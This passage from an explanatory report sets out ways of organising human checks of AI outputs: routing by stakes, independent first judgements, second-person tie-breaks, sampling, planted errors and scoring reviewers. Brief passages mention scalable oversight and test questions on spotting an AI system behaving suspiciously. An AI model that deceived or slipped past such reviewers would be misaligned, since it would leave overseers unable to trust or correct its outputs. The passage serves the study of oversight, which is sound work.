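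| Agreement between sources | Visible agreement discourages overrides | High only if the sources are independent | Strong in theory, limited in practice | One source counted as two |

Cues can reinforce one another only if each adds new information. Suppose the insurer's AI system drafts 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the reviewer is looking at an answer about flood damage with low stated confidence. Company records show that 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones concern floods, while 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones had low stated confidence. If passing a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, and she can't check the answer, she should reject it if it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

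Floods account for 60 of the wrong answers and 490 of the right ones, so an answer about floods has a 10.9% chance of being wrong. If low confidence is as informative for flood questions as for the rest, 24 of the 60 wrong answers and 49 of the 490 right ones have low confidence. This answer then has a 24 in 73, or about 33%, chance of being wrong, and she should reject it.

But the system may give low confidence to every flood question. The score would then not help separate the 60 wrong answers from the 490 right ones. The chance of an error would still be 10.9%, and rejecting the answer would be a mistake. In an intermediate case, where low confidence accompanies 80% of the wrong flood answers and 60% of the right ones, the chance would be 14%, still well below the threshold.

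The company can find out which is true by counting how often low confidence accompanies right and wrong answers to flood questions alone. If it has too few flood questions to tell, the reviewer should use only the stronger cue, which here is the subject of the question. She can also check the answer against the policy. At a 10.9% chance of error, accepting the answer unchecked costs on average about a third as much as rejecting a right one, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

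## Organising human checks of AI outputs and testing the checkers

The insurer's reviewer can work out what to do with one answer about floods. Her employer sends out thousands of answers, and has to decide which ones a person looks at, what that person sees first, and how to tell whether the checking works. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Sort outputs by how much harm a wrong one could do and how easily someone can check it.
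2. Where an output needs human judgement, have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the AI system's.
3. If the two disagree, ask another person who has seen neither answer.
4. Check a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.
5. Tell reviewers how their cases turned out.

The evidence is for the separate steps, and it is stronger for some than for others.

### Sorting by stakes and ease of checking

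A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. For the insurer, the sorting might look like this:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Software checks it (office opening hours) | Accept it and check a sample (the tone of a thank-you letter) |
| **Great harm if wrong** | A person checks every one against the source (flood cover) | People judge it independently (whether a claim is fraudulent) |

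If nobody at the company can judge an output that could do great harm, a human signature adds little. The company should then find other evidence or not use the output.

Sending people only the outputs an AI system is unsure about may add little accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. GPT-5-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, and more than 420 members of the public answered questions about science, long texts, facts and signs of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The best way of combining their answers by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that could easily be chance.

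People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfectly sorting questions between people and the model would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The model's confidence was too unreliable to identify those questions. On the deception questions, it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Experts might have corrected the model more often than these participants did, but a company should still sort by subject and possible harm, and use confidence only where it has tested the scores.

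Another option is to break a hard question into parts that people can check. Xu and colleagues tried this on questions where the model was least confident. It raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on questions about deception. For those, the model had broken down the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, without including any question about whether the AI system in it was behaving suspiciously. The figures for each source are rough because there were only 122 test questions across eight sources, but the failure on deception has a clear cause and could easily recur elsewhere.

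### Recording the reviewer's answer first

On the same 122 questions, Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The help was therefore clearest where people were least needed as overseers. It may also have helped where the model was wrong, since the second answer was sometimes correct, though people tended to fix on the first.

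A reviewer who has already written down an answer is harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI scores with ones that were at least two points off, which left 26 usable planted errors.

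The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct AI scores. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often notice a bad output without changing their own rating. But an expert has no reason to change her rating when she sees that the AI system's score is wrong. About 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a planted score. However, the experts raised no objection to more than half of the planted errors, and those errors would have gone through if the experts' job had been to approve the AI scores.

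Having checkers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer protects against mistaken acceptances, but it can cause mistaken overrides if the same person also has the last word. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists each diagnosed 75 prostate scans, first alone and then with an AI system's answer. They were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, and would have been right 69.3% of the time if they had always followed it. They disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans each and changed their answer on fewer than five.

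### Sending disagreements to a second person

*Beyond AI advice* describes an arrangement called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI system's answer.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. The table estimates the results for a typical 100 cases from the averages they report, so its totals are approximate.

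| First person and AI system | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Agree and are wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree, AI system right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Disagree, AI system wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **73.5** | **77.0** |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI system in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. But when the AI system was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Cases that mislead an AI system are presumably often hard for people too.

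The AI systems alone were right in about 77% of cases, so the tree beat AI advice without clearly beating AI. On yes-or-no questions, the tree rejects the AI system's answer only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h, the AI system with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the tree is more accurate than the AI system alone when

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

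If an AI system is right 90% of the time, each person must be right more than 75% of the time unaided. If it is right 98% of the time, like the insurer's system in an earlier example, each person must be right more than 87.5% of the time, and the threshold is higher still if people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. The tree did badly with fake hotel reviews, which people could recognise only 51.1% of the time. In three of the seven conditions that gave people AI explanations for these reviews, people with the AI's help did better than the tree. A company should therefore measure how well its reviewers do without AI before letting two of them outvote it.

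The outcome depends heavily on who the second person is. Results were 5.6 to 17 points better than when people got AI advice if one of the best performers broke the ties, and 1 to 3.3 points worse if one of the worst did. The best reviewers are therefore most useful as second judges, and they would see only the disagreements, which made up 22% to 49% of cases.

The comparison somewhat overstates the tree's advantage. The tree uses more human labour, and some of its advantage may come simply from having a second person. The researchers also recombined judgements that people had already made, so none of the reviewers knew they were breaking a tie. In a real office, a second reviewer who sees only disagreements might guess that the AI system had disagreed with the first reviewer. Mixing in some cases where the two agreed would make this harder to guess, and would also help with the next step.

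### Sampling the agreements

In the table above, 10 of the 66 agreed answers are wrong, or about 15%. The tree can't catch any of them. If a share e of the agreed answers is wrong, a random sample of n has a probability of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ of containing at least one error. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give the sample sizes for a different kind of audit, but the arithmetic is the same:

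| Share that is wrong | Sample for a 50% chance of finding an error | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If only 1% of the agreed answers are wrong, a random sample needs about 460 of them to have a 99% chance of including at least one error. Even after 90 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Small random samples are good for detecting that something has gone badly wrong, but to catch rare and serious errors, a company also needs to select the riskiest cases for checking.

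Whoever checks the sample must know the subject and should work out the answer from scratch. One of the biology videos in the study by Dong and colleagues placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they judged it alone. One commented that they didn't know enough to assess it, and adding more checkers with the same gap in their knowledge would not have helped.

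### Telling reviewers how they did

Routine checks decay partly because reviewers rarely hear about the errors they miss. Feedback is the natural remedy, but its form probably matters. At least 30 days after the eight radiologists' first session, Chen and colleagues showed them their own accuracy, the AI system's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 scans, this time with the AI system's answer visible from the start.

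On the 50 scans that appeared in both sessions, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it. The AI system alone was 70.0% accurate. When they overruled it in the second session, they were right only 35.3% of the time.

Feedback may still be useful despite this result. Chen and colleagues changed both the feedback and the order in which radiologists saw the AI system's answer, so one change may have hidden the effect of the other. Eight radiologists are also too few to reveal a modest benefit. The feedback gave only totals, which don't help a radiologist recognise scans the AI system gets wrong. People in the experiment with coloured dots learned the result of every trial, and their judgements improved greatly. It therefore seems better to show reviewers individual cases, with their own answer, the AI system's answer and the eventual result side by side, though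 Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Warnings, pauses and counter-arguments

Independent judgements take time, so many organisations would rather show people the AI system's answer first and encourage them to think about it. The simplest way is to warn them. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort shapes into two types or tell photographs from AI-generated images, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end of the session, but only 45% of the time in the middle. Some participants got neutral instructions, while others were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

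Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a measure of how well someone can tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. Advice raised it by 0.85 in the cautious group and 0.89 in the neutral group, a difference that could be chance. The cautious group gained less from right advice, by a margin that chance does not easily explain, and was not clearly better protected from wrong advice. The effect was small, since the two groups accepted 76.8% and 77.8% of the advice, and it varied between the four versions of the experiment. But a general warning contains no information about which answers are wrong, so at best people will reject more advice, both right and wrong.

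Well-timed interruptions look more promising. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, when people rated their trust in the AI system above 8 out of 10, some of them saw a counter-explanation (a reason the answer might be wrong) with the next answer. This reduced mistaken acceptances by 10–23% in those moments, depending on the task, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them with every answer. In the experiment with an overconfident AI system, people with high trust did worse when they saw them every time than when they saw none.

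A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced errors and raised accuracy, but showing the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds when trust was low did not. The researchers tested the pauses only on school science questions and at moments of very high or low trust, so we can't tell from this whether a doctor would benefit from waiting ten seconds before every decision.

These methods would be awkward to use at work because they depend on knowing how much a person trusts the system at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Asking a doctor for a trust rating after every patient would add another interruption.

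### When there is too much to review

All of these measures assume that reviewers have time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

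| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests with little scrutiny. However, reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Automated review may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or those faults may take longer to appear.

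*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that automated review removes the problem of volume, although heavy volume may have driven developers to use it. In the survey, 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's review comments are valid, which adds to the checking.

Coding agents can create a similar stream of decisions by asking for permission before they run a command. A company can test how often users refuse harmful requests by planting some in an environment where approving them does no damage. This refusal rate is a better measure of users' attention than the overall approval rate, which could be high even if users read every request, because nearly all of them may be harmless.

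When reviewers cannot keep up, checking a few outputs carefully may be better than glancing at all of them. Suppose an AI system drafts 500 answers a day and ten are wrong. Reviewers who glance at all 500 might catch one error. If they instead spent the day on the 50 riskiest answers, and those contained five of the errors, a detection rate of 80% would catch four. The company would then have to acknowledge that nobody had reviewed the other 450 answers.

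Bodkin and colleagues go further, proposing that independent auditors pick a piece of an AI laboratory's research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, releases that depend on it would wait until they can. This is only a proposal so far, but it addresses a weakness of ordinary sign-off, which is that people can approve work just as easily when they don't understand it.

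### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, see the same 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI system, of which 100 are wrong. Each overrides 12% of the answers.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden, of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Right answers overridden, of 900 | 30 | 100 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 75% | 17% |
| Final accuracy | 96% | 82% |
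| d′ | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Under the framework of Schoeffer and colleagues, if every override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one, final accuracy equals the AI system's accuracy plus the justified overrides minus the mistaken ones. For Ana that is 90 + 9 − 3 = 96%, and for Ben 90 + 2 − 10 = 82%. The company would get better results by accepting every AI output than by having Ben check them.

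Final accuracy depends on how good the AI system is, so it is a poor way to compare reviewers who work with different systems. For that, d′ is better:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers overridden) − z(share of right answers overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Ana's shares are 90% and 3.3%, so her score is 1.28 + 1.83 = 3.1. Ben's are 20% and 11.1%, so his is −0.84 + 1.22 = 0.4. By the same formula, the experts who rated teaching videos score about 1.1, and the car buyers studied by Mishra and colleagues about 0.3.

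A reviewer who becomes stricter catches more errors but also rejects more good answers, and in the standard model her d′ stays the same. This makes d′ useful for choosing a remedy. A reviewer with a high d′ who passes too many errors may only need to hear that errors are more serious than she thought. Ben, whose d′ is low, needs better evidence, more training or a different job, and telling him to be more sceptical would not help.

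Ben's mistakes do less harm if an override sends an answer back for rewriting instead of reversing it. If a needlessly rejected answer counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer that reaches a customer counts as 20, the total harm is 2,000 when everything is accepted, 1,700 when Ben reviews and 230 when Ana does, not counting their time. Ben's reviewing is now slightly better than no review, and would be whenever a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as a needless rejection.

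If reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI system's, the company can also use the before-and-after measures from the first section, which Schemmer and colleagues named in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI system's right answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI system is wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas.

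The people who received AI advice in the ten datasets scored 34% on relative AI reliance and 80% on relative self-reliance, so they needed to accept correct AI advice more often. A single average would hide this, and it can also hide the side effects of a new display. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Neither measure covers cases where the person and the AI system made the same mistake, so they do not replace the sample of agreements.

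### Planting errors

All of these scores require somebody to know which answers were wrong, including the ones the reviewer accepted. Ana accepted 880 answers, ten of them wrong, and a random sample of 100 would have about a one in three chance of containing none of those ten. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the company plants them itself and knows where they are.

A small number of seeds gives only a rough score. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. A colleague who catches 22 of 30 may be no better. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 seeds. That is a lot for one person to review, so it usually makes more sense to score a team or add up results over a year.

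Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Dong and colleagues found that experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They had also removed planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. That was fair to the experts, but the DNA mistake that all 12 missed required outside knowledge. A company that wants realistic planted errors should copy errors that its reviewers have missed before.

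Seeds can help estimate how many real errors get through. If the reviewer who caught 18 of 30 seeds also found 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in all, and she missed about eight. Allowing for the uncertainty in her detection rate, the total could be from 16 to 28. If the seeds were easier to catch than the real errors, the total could be even higher.

If one answer in 50 is wrong and the company plants an equal number of errors, reviewers see errors twice as often and may stay more alert than they would without the test. Somebody must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. If the company penalises reviewers only for missing planted errors, they will learn to reject anything that looks slightly odd, so it should also mix in answers it knows to be right and count how many of those they reject.
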